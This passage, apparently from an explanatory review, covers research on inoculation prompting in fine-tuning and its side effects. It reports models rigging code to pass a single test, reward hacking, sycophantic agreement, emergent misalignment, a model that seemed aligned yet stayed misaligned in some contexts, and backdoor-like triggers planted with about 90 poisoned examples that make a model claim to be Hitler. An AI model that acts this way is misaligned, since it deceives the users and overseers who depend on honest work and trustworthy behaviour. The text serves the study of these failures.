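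They then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the answers alone. When they tested the model on 100 unrelated requests without that sentence, it almost always answered in English, and often in capitals. When the training sentence was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. No example had shown one trait without the other, so the answers alone could not have separated them. They did three training runs for each version. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar results and separated the two traits more cleanly. In GPT-4.1, the sentence about Spanish also made the model learn capitals less strongly, and the researchers could not explain why.

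The model will *not* carry over the trait that the sentence names, which is the reverse of what an operator would expect from a stated intention. If an operator wanted capitals and made this clear by writing "You always capitalize your responses" above every example, the model would later answer in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose the model gives Spanish a probability p of 0.01 normally, and 0.90 once it has read that it always speaks Spanish. Fine-tuning reduces the loss −ln p. If the choice is between just two languages, and z is the internal score that favours Spanish, the push on that score is

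$$-\frac{d(-\ln p)}{dz} = 1 - p$$

Adding the sentence reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10. The push towards capitals stays the same, because the sentence doesn't mention them.

On this account the meaning of the sentence matters, and two further experiments support that. For the insecure code, a prompt about code with subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, while a very similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit sentence about Spanish, although "You are Alice" worked less well than the one about capitals. The name "Bob" is not a description, and it worked through an association the model had already learned.

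None of this makes the original answers indeterminate. Without an added sentence, the model learned both traits, which is reasonable because every example had both. The researchers who wanted capitals also had a definite aim before they wrote the sentence.

### Cheating, flattery and insults

In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tried the technique on faults that developers worry about. In each of four settings, the training answers combined something useful with something unwanted.

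| Model | Useful and unwanted parts of the examples | Words added during training | Later behaviour without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Working Python; answers rigged to pass the one test shown | A request for code that passes only that test | More correct programs, less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews; high ratings whenever "ambiance" comes up | A statement that such reviews score higher | Much better ratings when the pattern is reversed |
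| Gemma 2B | Solving maths problems; telling a user who is always right that they are right | A statement that the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with users who are wrong |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive replies on Reddit; insults | A request for a mean reply | Less harassment, slightly more persuasion |

Most results are averages over at least five training runs. In the coding task, two of the four added instructions produced a model that did better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse. Leaving the training data unchanged and asking for a general solution at test time also worked much worse. In the restaurant task, a false statement that reviews mentioning food score higher helped little, so the statement had to match the actual pattern.

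If the explanation about surprise is right, the instructions that best bring out a fault before training should also be the best at preventing it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four cases. In a fifth, the coding task with Qwen 2, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet several still worked. Wichers and colleagues suggest that this model had not yet learned to follow instructions, which would explain why it didn't cheat but not why the instructions helped. The explanation about surprise is therefore probably incomplete.

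Small changes in wording could matter a lot. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". The method also requires developers to know about a fault before training. Preliminary tests suggested that longer training weakens the effect. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

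### When the words become a trigger

Inoculated models can still misbehave if a prompt is related to their training. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, which surprised them because the prompt describes the opposite of what the models were trained to do.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well without a prompt, but they gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code gave such answers.

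Another test mixed 90 harmless-looking answers that match facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a later question contained that instruction, models trained on this data said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. Using "When roleplaying, be funny!" instead had no effect on some models but led others to claim to be Hitler in up to 90% of answers. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim.

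A listener who understood the original prompt as an explanation of the examples would treat its negation as a reason to stop. These models apparently responded partly to the similarity between the two sentences. The placebo tests therefore show that the meaning of an added sentence affects what a model learns from it, but the trigger tests show that the model has not learned a rule that simply follows that meaning. A differently worded prompt did better in the same setting, with the behaviour returning only under prompts very close to it. Dubiński and colleagues warn against expecting either pattern in general.

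### The same reward with different instructions

These experiments all used fixed examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, so researchers can hold the reward rule constant but not the answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in this setting, using the kind of training that the company applies to its products. In reward hacking, a model collects reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. An inoculation prompt here describes hacking as acceptable in the coding tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, such prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that one model looked well behaved after later training on human feedback but was still misaligned in some contexts.

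This result is the closest to the operator's situation, because rewarding the same conduct had different effects once the instructions permitted it. But permitting the conduct doesn't state what the reward was for. The designers wanted working programs, and the prompt did not have to include that information.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own answers avoids the problem with triggers. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then trained it on about 6,000 of those answers under the same instruction. They trained another copy on answers from a different model. When the test included the instruction, 11.6% of the first model's answers to the eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% of the second's. Harmless or opposite versions of the instruction no longer had any effect on the first model. Training on its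 own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

### Principles and reasons

A developer can also describe what they want in general terms and use that description to shape the examples. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Later, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ratings for harmlessness.

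Here the description comes before the pointing, because the principles decide which answers count as good examples. That makes the method a poor test of whether words settle what an example refers to. Changing the principles also changes the examples, so a difference in behaviour could come from either.

Tan and colleagues report another experiment, in which Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner found that removing explanatory context from the training data increased reward hacking, even though the outcome labels were perfect. Correct labels were therefore not enough to determine what the model learned from the answers.

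A model can also supply reasons itself, in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic's training included such reasoning, but the scoring ignored it. Dubiński and colleagues added reasoning to the false trivia answers that one model had written for another. This made misaligned answers less common when test prompts included the original instruction or a similar one, but did not eliminate them. Even an instruction to give *right* answers could still trigger them.
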